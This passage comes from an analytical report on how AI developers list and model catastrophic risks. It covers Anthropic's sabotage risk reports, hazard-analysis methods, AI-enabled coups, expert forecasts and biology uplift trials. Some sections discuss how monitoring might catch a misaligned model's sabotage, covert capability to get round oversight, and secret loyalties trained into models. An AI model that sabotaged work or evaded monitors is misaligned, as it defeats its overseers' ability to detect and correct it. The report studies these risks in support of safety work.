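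The defences include automatic monitoring of Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), checks on proposed changes to the company's code, and general security monitoring. In August Anthropic argued that such measures would probably stop reversible sabotage before it led to catastrophe. It reasoned that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would notice at least one and could then act.

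That argument is weakest where a single act is enough to cause harm. Anthropic had recognised this problem in an earlier trial of the method. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The full text (Anthropic, 2025) weighed four sources of reassurance for each pathway: the model's abilities, its goals and tendencies, the staff's ability to detect and respond, and anything peculiar to that pathway. Evidence from the model's behaviour gave strong reassurance about long schemes that required reliable execution and concealment, but less about one-off actions.

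Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment, but the sabotage model is hard to test because successful sabotage would go unnoticed. In August Anthropic therefore rested much of its case on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight on purpose. A clean record is good evidence of safety only if that claim is true. Otherwise, the record could look clean whether or not sabotage had occurred.

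METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its reviewers added that they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no developer can have before release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal site, notes that by August Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

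### Finding risks that nobody has listed

Anthropic's case also requires that the eight pathways cover nearly all of the danger, and its main support for this is that its staff thought hard and found no others. Older industries have several systematic methods for finding hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that AI developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but do not describe any such method.

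A *fault tree* starts with the catastrophe and works backward, asking at each level what would have to go wrong. In the electricity case, a three-week blackout requires three things. The attackers have a capable model (M). Engineers fail to restore power by hand (H). And the attackers get past the developer's controls, either by breaking down the model's refusals (R) or by stealing a copy of it (S). In logical notation:

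blackout = M AND H AND (R OR S)

Two combinations of failures are just sufficient to cause the blackout: {M, H, R} and {M, H, S}. Engineers call these *minimal cut sets*. Reliable manual control would block both, because H appears in each, while perfect refusals would block only the first. An analyst who studied only the model would miss manual control, the most useful safeguard, because it belongs to the electricity companies.

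An *event tree* runs the other way, from a single starting event to its possible endings. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases, without enough safeguards, a model able to create very convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access). The tree branches first on whether anyone adapts the model for an attack, then on whether existing defences detect the attack and, if they don't, on whether it compromises critical infrastructure. Only one of the tree's four endings is a catastrophe.

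The direction of analysis therefore affects whether a list drifts toward minor concerns. A team that works backward starts from a harm that already meets the severity floor. Working forward turns up mostly lesser harms, because most chains of events end in one, and these will fill the list if the team includes everything it finds. But forward analysis can find a catastrophe that nobody thought to put at the top of a fault tree. *Bow-tie analysis* combines the two methods around one central event, such as the loss of control over an AI agent, with the causes on one side, the consequences on the other and barriers along both.

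Another old method examines a system one component at a time and scores each way it could fail. Analysts commonly multiply three scores from 1 to 10: how severe the failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. A model that deceived its trainers might score 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 10 for difficulty of detection, which gives 200. A common but visible nuisance with scores of 3, 9 and 2 would get 54. The third score raises the ranking of failures that are hard to detect, which counters the usual advantage of harms that are easy to measure.

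Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. They first name the losses they want to avoid, then map who or what controls each process, including managers and teams as well as software. For every instruction on the map, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it and it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out what could cause each failure. For a safety team's order to halt a release, the four failures might be that the team never gives the order, that the order also blocks an urgent security fix, that it arrives after customers have the model, and that managers lift it too soon.

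Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent that works inside a developer. He found technical, human, organisational and operational causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. This is encouraging, but the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also found new causes of a known danger rather than a new catastrophe. He reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in an ordinary software service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

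Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use, combines causal chains with estimates of likelihood and severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies the method for AI systems. Assessors go through a catalogue of a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold the rest constant and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence as well as from error, because a system can do more damage by succeeding at a harmful task than by failing at a useful one.

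Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, but their scoring rule keeps minor scenarios from diluting grave ones. When assessors write several scenarios for one group of abilities, the group takes the highest risk level among them rather than the average. They present the method as a spreadsheet tool in early user testing, so it is more a proposal than a record of results.

*Open-ended red-teaming* is less formal. Testers attack a model as an adversary might, without a script or a specific harm to look for, and report whatever surprises them. This can reveal behaviours that no catalogue lists. It is much less suited to finding dangers that arise only when millions of people use a model, or when institutions come to depend on it. Testers also need to decide what to do with their findings, since most of what a person can get a chatbot to do in a few hours will be far below any severity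 floor.

A careful outside reader can sometimes do as well as any of these methods. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and pointed out that the overall argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The danger was already on the list, but its risk model was incomplete.

### Gradual disempowerment

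Most developers' risk models describe an event, such as an attack or an act of sabotage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any such event.

On their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions can carry on without human participation, and the pressure to look after people fades. The changes also reinforce one another, as those who grow rich from AI gain more influence over laws and public opinion. This can happen without anyone intending it or any individual model rebelling, because each firm replaces its staff when its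 competitors do.

The best reply is that people would still be able to resist. If AI systems do what their users ask, citizens can use them to follow events, organise and manage their property. Voters could tax the new wealth long before they became powerless. Supporters of the argument answer that people can understand a problem and still be unable to act on it together, and that whichever country or company holds back first would lose ground to its competitors. The disagreement is largely about whether votes and property rights would remain effective once nobody needed human labour, which is a political question that testing a model cannot settle.

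None of the three developers' lists covers a gradual loss of influence. The nearest entry is the automated-research threshold, where Anthropic mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", but a loss over thirty years would not be rapid. The outcome could count as irremediable under OpenAI's admission criteria, but their requirement for a test would probably still exclude it, because the cause is how a whole society uses many models.

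### Accumulating harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, typically caused by a very powerful AI system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic instability. A society could survive any one of these alone, but together they wear down its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have absorbed causes a collapse.

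This is the most serious argument for including entries that would otherwise seem to dilute the list. If fraud and disinformation weaken the institutions people would need in a pandemic, a list limited to single large events leaves out part of the risk of a pandemic. The methods in the previous part can represent this. Wisakanto and colleagues include "accrual", in which small harms add up to a large one, among the ways a risk can spread through society. Without it, their highest-score rule would miss the effect, because fifty moderate scenarios would get the same rating as one.

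Critics can reply that societies also repair themselves. Spam led to spam filters, and banks changed their procedures after waves of card fraud. Someone who counts the damage but not the repairs will predict collapse from almost any new technology. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, because nearly every harm weakens trust or institutions a little and so could qualify for the list.

A developer could address this by holding accumulation to the same standard as any other entry. The developer would have to specify in the risk model which capacity is wearing down, how far it can fall before recovery fails, and what evidence would count against the claim. One example of such evidence would be countries with a lot of AI-enabled fraud recovering from floods and financial crises as quickly as before. Some existing entries cover individual parts of Kasirzadeh's account, including Google's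 entry on manipulation and both companies' entries on cyberattacks, but none covers the combination.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about the risk of a person or small group using AI to seize power. Someone who wants to take over a country today needs many others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. AI systems that could replace these people would remove that check.

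"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions then use, including the armed forces. Or a few people, perhaps at a single AI company, could have sole access to abilities far beyond anyone else's.

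In a risk model of an AI-enabled coup, the bottleneck is the need for human cooperation. The case for listing the risk is strong, because the outcome could be very severe and hard to reverse, and many people in history have had the motive. The best objection is that a coup would require many steps. It needs physical force and some public acceptance, armies would first have to hand over a great deal to machines, and courts, rival agencies and other companies with similar models could all intervene. Davidson and colleagues want protections in place early, because the people who would have to introduce them later might be the ones planning the coup.

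Neither OpenAI nor Google lists this danger. Anthropic covers part of it under automated research. It recommends that developers show that even insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. It also wants evidence that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into a model, such as a secret loyalty. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

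The August Risk Report rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, partly because few people would have a motive for it. Davidson and colleagues would probably dispute that, since personal power is a familiar motive. This risk also creates a conflict of interest that the other entries do not, because the executives who approve the list are among the people the risk model describes. Their decision to leave it out is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small.

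### The "normal technology" objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to the emphasis on such catastrophes altogether. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New abilities may appear quickly in a laboratory, but organisations take a long time to adopt them, especially where mistakes could cause serious harm. That delay gives people time to notice problems and respond.

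They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, and so warn that policies that treat it as likely could do harm, for example by concentrating powerful AI in a few companies' hands, which would create a single point of failure. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand many kinds of shocks, including unforeseen ones. They also argue that the best defences against misuse are often outside the model. An AI system that writes an email usually has too little information to determine whether the email is part of a fraud, whereas the recipient's email provider has better evidence.

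The fault tree for the blackout supports them on this last point, because manual control at the electricity companies blocked both routes. Following this advice would help developers write better risk models, because they would take the "existing defences" part as seriously as the "source of the hazard".

The objection is less convincing as a reason to drop the lists. Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on wide adoption. A small group of attackers needs just one capable model and can use it without going through a large organisation's procurement process. The sabotage Anthropic describes would take place inside an AI company, where staff use the newest systems first. Resilience also has limits, since a hospital that copes well with ordinary emergencies could still fail in a severe pandemic.

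The two approaches also assign work to different people. Electricity companies and health services can build resilience but cannot test an unreleased model, as its developer can. Resilience has no entry on any of the lists and arguably does not need one, because it is a way to reduce many risks rather than a risk itself. But resilience gives a developer a reason to share its risk models with the organisations whose defences appear in them.

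### What a causal path can establish

A good risk model can show that a catastrophe could happen through steps that are all consistent with what people know about attackers, institutions and AI. That is enough to meet OpenAI's "plausible" criterion. The model can also show which safeguard blocks the most routes to the catastrophe, and critics can use it to dispute a particular step instead of the whole idea.

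A diagram of a risk model cannot show how likely the catastrophe is. Wisakanto and colleagues write the probability of a simple misuse scenario as the probability that the dangerous ability exists, times the probability that someone then misuses it, times the probability that the misuse leads to harm. Suppose a risk model has five steps, each of which depends on the one before. If every step has a 50% chance, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. If every step has a 10% chance, the diagram is the same but the chain has a 0.001% chance, about 3,000 times lower.

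A reader may find the blackout more believable when the scenario specifies how many criminals are involved and takes place in January, but each added condition makes that exact scenario less likely. The opposite mistake is to judge an entry by a single scenario. If twenty independent paths to the same catastrophe each have a 1% chance, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them happens, so showing that one path is improbable is not enough to justify removing the entry from the list.

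## Expert rankings and numerical estimates

A developer may have ten plausible risk models and only enough testers for four. To choose between them, it needs some idea of which catastrophes are most likely and which would be worst. It can ask experts to score the risks, or split each risk into parts, estimate a number for each part and calculate a total. Many of those numbers also come from expert opinion, because nobody has data on an event that has never happened.

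Experts can help keep a list focused on the gravest harms because they can give weight to a catastrophe that has never been recorded. But a developer can lose this advantage when it combines their answers. One very common scoring method can rank a small harm above an enormous one even when the experts have judged both correctly.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance framework for Californian and European law, has four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the first three. It is still working out an approach for manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

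But the document contains no probabilities. OpenAI estimates risk "where appropriate and practicable" using three tiers in a category, which describe what a model can do. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI thinks a model in the second cyber tier has a one-in-ten chance of contributing to a catastrophe next year or a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

Anthropic expresses its risk estimates in words. When it changed its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", readers learned that the estimate had risen but not by how much, and two people at the company could agree on "low" while having very different odds in mind.

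The vagueness is partly due to the lack of an agreed better method. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the term means. Historical records rarely show what part AI played. Expert judgement is slow and expensive to collect, and experts struggle when they have no data to start from.

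Jackson and colleagues also expect that it will get harder to estimate how much risk AI adds as attackers build AI into their ordinary work. To make that estimate, an analyst needs to know how much risk there would be without AI.

### A survey of 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. This lets experts change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior.

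For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the five years to 2030. The main scenario was business as usual, with no new AI-specific precautions. The four highest-scoring risks were:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Nearest entry on the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lists |
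|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | Several |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI "race" | 3.49 | 16.6% | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Weapons on all three; cyberattacks on two |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | None directly |

False or misleading information came fifth. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume pragmatic precautions, every risk stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

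These results support the view that developers' lists are too narrow, since two of the four highest-scoring dangers have no direct entry on any of the three lists. A developer that leaves out power centralisation is disagreeing with a large panel and ought to explain why.

But a developer shouldn't copy the ranking into its framework. The survey defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or unquantifiable damage to civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The survey question, as published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, did not say that the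 harm had to come from a single event. One expert could therefore give a high chance of "catastrophe" by adding up five years of ordinary fraud, while another gave the same answer with a pandemic in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and an AI race is more a cause of accidents than a harm in itself. Treating the 18 risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would ignore these connections and give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

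The average severity score is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is the sum of each severity level, from 1 to 5, multiplied by its probability. A risk that is certain to cause level-3 harm scores 3.0, but so does a risk with equal chances of level 1, which is almost no harm, and level 5, which is a catastrophe. In the survey, level 3 covered 1 to 99 casualties, and level 5 began at a million deaths. In a milder example from the results, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities have the same average, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were noticeably more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer choosing entries for a catastrophic-risk list should look at the probability of level-5 harm and ignore the average.

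### Forecasts of a single catastrophe

A narrower question leaves experts less room to interpret it differently. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts for a single event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The forecasts came from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records.

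The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The institute then asked how that estimate would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments.

In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept such models closed and protected them against jailbreaking (tricks that get round a model's refusals), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. If an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year. A developer can't achieve the full reduction alone, because part of it depends on the DNA companies.

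Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Although this meets the condition for the 1.5% estimate, the yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now.

A later survey by the same institute is a reason to hesitate before relying on expert forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI models. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the AI group, although the differences between groups of forecasters are statistically noisy.

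Experts had expected AI to take longer to pass a difficult test than it did, and they had overestimated how much the AI models of mid-2025 would help a beginner in the laboratory. The 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI having passed the test, and anyone who assumed that a model with that score would be a good laboratory coach probably set the estimate too high. After 65 of the forecasters saw the trial's results, their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

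Opinions varied enormously around the medians. In the first round of this later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, which is at most one outbreak in 20,000 years. Another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more, which is at least one outbreak a century. The range became much narrower after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something or moved toward the group, and it isn't possible to tell which from their agreement alone.

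Touzet and colleagues point out that an expert may overestimate a recent, prominent failure or a widely discussed theoretical risk compared with duller, more common ones. This bias could move a minor risk up the list as easily as a catastrophic one, depending on which is getting attention.

### Calculating a risk from its parts

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to make such estimates more systematic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a simple equation, which for cyberattacks is:

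expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. That is 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $100 million in damage a year. If AI brings in 50 more groups, doubles the number of attempts each group makes and raises the success rate to 3%, there are 3,000 attempts, 90 successes and $450 million in damage. The total damage is 4.5 times as large, although no single factor more than doubled.

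The first step in practice is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method, which can give up to 560 combinations, and narrowed these to nine scenarios. The nine range from amateurs sending deceptive emails to a state stealing secrets.

When cutting scenarios, Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed those they considered unrealistic. This makes sense when the aim is to test a method, because common attacks leave data. A developer that used the same rules for a catastrophic-risk list would drop many of the unprecedented events that the list is meant to cover. Murray and colleagues did keep some novel elements for variety, and two of their scenarios involve sabotage of critical infrastructure. But they measured every outcome in dollars for simplicity, so deaths from a power cut would count only as an economic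 loss.

The next step is to estimate each factor in a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, past cases and specialists' advice. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one person in a field with plenty of records. A reviewer of figures for an AI takeover would have much less to check them against.

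The team then asked experts how AI would change the factors. In each question, the team specified the hardest task in a hacking test that an AI model could reliably solve, and the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step with that model's help. For every answer, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The process was laborious, with one scenario requiring 50 such answers from each person. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

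Those nine covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For all nine scenarios, the team also had a language model answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for each factor from the range that person gave. It multiplies these values to get one possible figure for yearly damage, then repeats the process. The resulting spread of figures gives estimates such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage".

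In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the damage appeared to fall. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

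For the ransomware scenario, where human experts and the language model estimated the same thing, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The experts also made mistakes, and one gave a value for the AI-assisted case that was a third of the figure for no AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

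They publish the numbers anyway because numbers make disagreement specific. Two analysts who both call a risk "significant" may never discover that one expects many new attackers and the other expects the same attackers to do more damage. Separate estimates for the number of attackers and the damage each one does let them see where they differ and look for evidence on that point. A number can also turn out to be wrong, while "significantly more" fits almost any outcome. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage that doesn't happen, somebody has to revise the model.

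The most serious technical difficulty is that the factors are correlated. If an attack has three independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. But if one very capable AI model makes all three steps easy and a weaker one fails at all three, the chance could be close to 20%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, and that accounting for correlations among even ten factors would mean estimating 45 pairwise relationships. SaferAI's method partly addresses this by asking about each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and by tying many of the estimates to the same measure of AI ability.

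The method also has a limited range. Murray and colleagues intend it for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and do not claim that it works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. It probably would not work for gradual disempowerment either.

### How a scoring table can promote the smaller harm

Most organisations score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity, multiply the two scores and rank the risks from highest product to lowest. They don't run simulations. The figures below are invented, and the scores assume a typical scale.

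| Risk | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 30 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 27 |
| Y | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10,000 |
| Z | 30% | 2,000 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 600 |

X scores twice as high as Y, although Y's expected death toll is about 370 times as high. The error comes from treating labels as quantities, not from misjudging either risk. On the severity scale, for example, Y counts as two and a half times as bad as X, but it would kill more than 33,000 times as many people if it happened.

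Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such tables can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. They do worst when severe events are rare and mild events are common, and can then be less useful than choosing at random. Candidates for a catastrophic-risk list tend to fit this pattern, so a company that used an ordinary scoring table would see its list drift toward lesser harms even if nobody there intended it.

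A severity floor prevents the worst of this. X is far below the floor for OpenAI's main list, so it would drop out before anyone ranked it. The floor has to be applied before the ranking, because reviewers will find X harder to remove once they see it at the top of a finished table. OpenAI's compliance framework has a much lower floor, where a risk can qualify with just over 50 deaths from one incident. A version of X that killed 60 people would meet that floor and, on the scale used here, still outrank Y.

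Risks above the floor can still be ranked in the wrong order. Z qualifies for OpenAI's main list and scores more than three times as high as Y, even though its expected deaths are about one-seventeenth of Y's. The scale in Saeri and colleagues' survey would separate risks even less clearly, since its fourth level runs from 100 deaths to a million. A developer could rank the risks on its list better by roughly estimating the probability and death toll of each and multiplying the two.

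This has its own weakness, because nobody knows Y's probability. If the yearly chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected toll falls to 1,000 deaths a year. At 0.01% it is 100, and at about one in 37,000 it equals X's 27. Below that, X is the larger risk. The forecasters in the outbreak survey disagreed by a factor of 200. If they disagreed in the same way about Y, with a quarter at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, the expected toll would be 50 deaths a year at the lower figure and 10,000 at the higher. Y would be a larger risk than X at both figures, but whether it was larger than Z would depend on which forecasters the developer asked.

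Expected deaths can also mislead in the opposite direction. Someone could describe a scenario that kills a billion people and give it a yearly chance of one in ten million. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, nearly four times that of X, but nobody could distinguish that probability from one in ten billion. If developers ranked risks by expected deaths alone, the most extravagant scenarios would tend to rank highest. Before calculating expected deaths, developers need a written causal path that critics can challenge.

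### Two government rankings

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, for which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. They separately judged each problem's risk of causing cancer, other illness, damage to nature and damage to things such as property. They had little data for many comparisons and relied heavily on judgement.

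The experts' rankings did not match the agency's priorities. They considered indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas) and the thinning of the ozone layer serious risks, but the agency was doing relatively little about either. It put a great deal of effort into hazardous-waste sites, which the experts ranked lower. Overall, the agency's programmes followed public concern more closely than they followed the experts.

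That looks like displacement on a national scale, but it is partly defensible. Congress had written many of the priorities into law, and voters are entitled to care about things the experts left out of the comparison, such as whether people had chosen to run a risk and whether its burden fell fairly. A national count of cancers doesn't capture the grievance of a family living beside a chemical dump.

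Frontier developers face pressure from customers and the press, much as governments face pressure from voters. The American case suggests that even a good ranking won't redirect staff by itself. Finding out whether it has requires comparing the ranking with a record of how money and working hours were spent.

The British government's National Risk Register illustrates a different problem, a short time horizon. The register plots possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, and for years it covered likelihood over only the next two years. An event with a 1% yearly chance has about a 2% chance of happening in two years but a 63% chance over a century. A minister who sees the 2% figure can reasonably leave the risk to a successor, as can every later minister. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the short horizon and the neglect of unlikely but very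 damaging events. The government has since lengthened the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards.

The register also shows how much an estimate depends on which version of an event officials assess. They used a "reasonable worst case", which leaves out possibilities they regard as too remote. The 2017 edition gave a worst case of hundreds of thousands of deaths for pandemic influenza, but suggested up to 100 for other new infectious diseases. COVID-19 was in the second category and killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The impact estimate was too low by a factor of more than 2,000, which a better formula for combining likelihood and impact would not have corrected.

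AI developers can make the same mistake when they assess only one scenario for each risk on their list. Assessing several, including one that staff think is probably too extreme, would make a risk's rank depend less on which scenario they chose.

### From estimates to thresholds

Aviation regulators use risk estimates directly. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. This is a *risk threshold*, which limits the chance of harm itself, unlike a capability threshold.

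MIT Sloan has described the catastrophic risks in the 272-expert survey as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The survey's estimates do exceed those thresholds, and it is fair to be alarmed that experts believe the risks are so high. But the estimates are averages of personal opinion about unprecedented events, whereas aviation engineers can base theirs on component tests and long flight records.

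*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people ultimately care about, but much harder to apply reliably. It recommends that a company first decide how much risk is too much, use that figure to help choose its capability thresholds, and then base decisions about particular models mainly on the capability thresholds.

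A developer could use the outbreak forecasts to set a capability threshold. Suppose it decides that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate that chance if a future laboratory trial found AI more helpful. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI-assisted novices succeeded and 0.7% if 25% did. If the risk rises in a straight line between those points, each additional percentage point in the success rate adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, and the developer would reach its limit at a success rate of about 10%. It could adopt that rate as the threshold in its framework and run trials to check whether a new model had crossed it.

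The estimate helped the developer set the rule here. Without it, the developer might have picked 10% or 40% for no stated reason. But it would be unwise to decide whether to release a model on the estimate alone. If the true slope is half as steep, the limit is 15%, and if it is ten times as steep, the limit is 5.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect in a small trial. A company under commercial pressure could also choose a forecaster whose estimated slope allowed it to release on schedule. A capability threshold fixed in advance is harder to manipulate because outsiders can repeat the test.

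Forecasters also cannot tell the developer whether 0.1 percentage points is acceptable. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, it means 100 expected deaths a year, mostly among people who never agreed to the risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level. Until they do, each developer chooses it for everyone else, usually without writing it down.

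## Experiments that raise or lower a risk's priority

An experiment usually tests one link in a risk model. For the blackout scenario, researchers can give an AI model a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. This test can't show whether engineers would restore the power by hand, or how many people would die if the engineers failed.

Researchers mostly run two kinds of experiment. In an *uplift trial*, they give an AI model to some people, withhold it from others and compare how well both groups do a task. In an *autonomy test*, the model works alone. Both kinds leave most of the steps to an attack untested. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" toward a biological attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon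 and release it. The whole sequence is very hard to test, so researchers test parts of it.

An experimental result should change a risk's priority more when it concerns a step that attackers already find hard. Suppose attackers succeed at one step 90% of the time and at the next 2% of the time, so that 1.8% of attacks work. An AI model that makes the first step certain raises the total only to 2%, while one that raises success at the second step to 20% raises the total tenfold, to 18%. Developers therefore need a risk model that estimates how hard each step is before they choose an experiment, or they may spend months measuring help that barely changes an attack's chance of success.

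### Novices in a biology laboratory

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory, which took place near Boston in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

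For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The virus was a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

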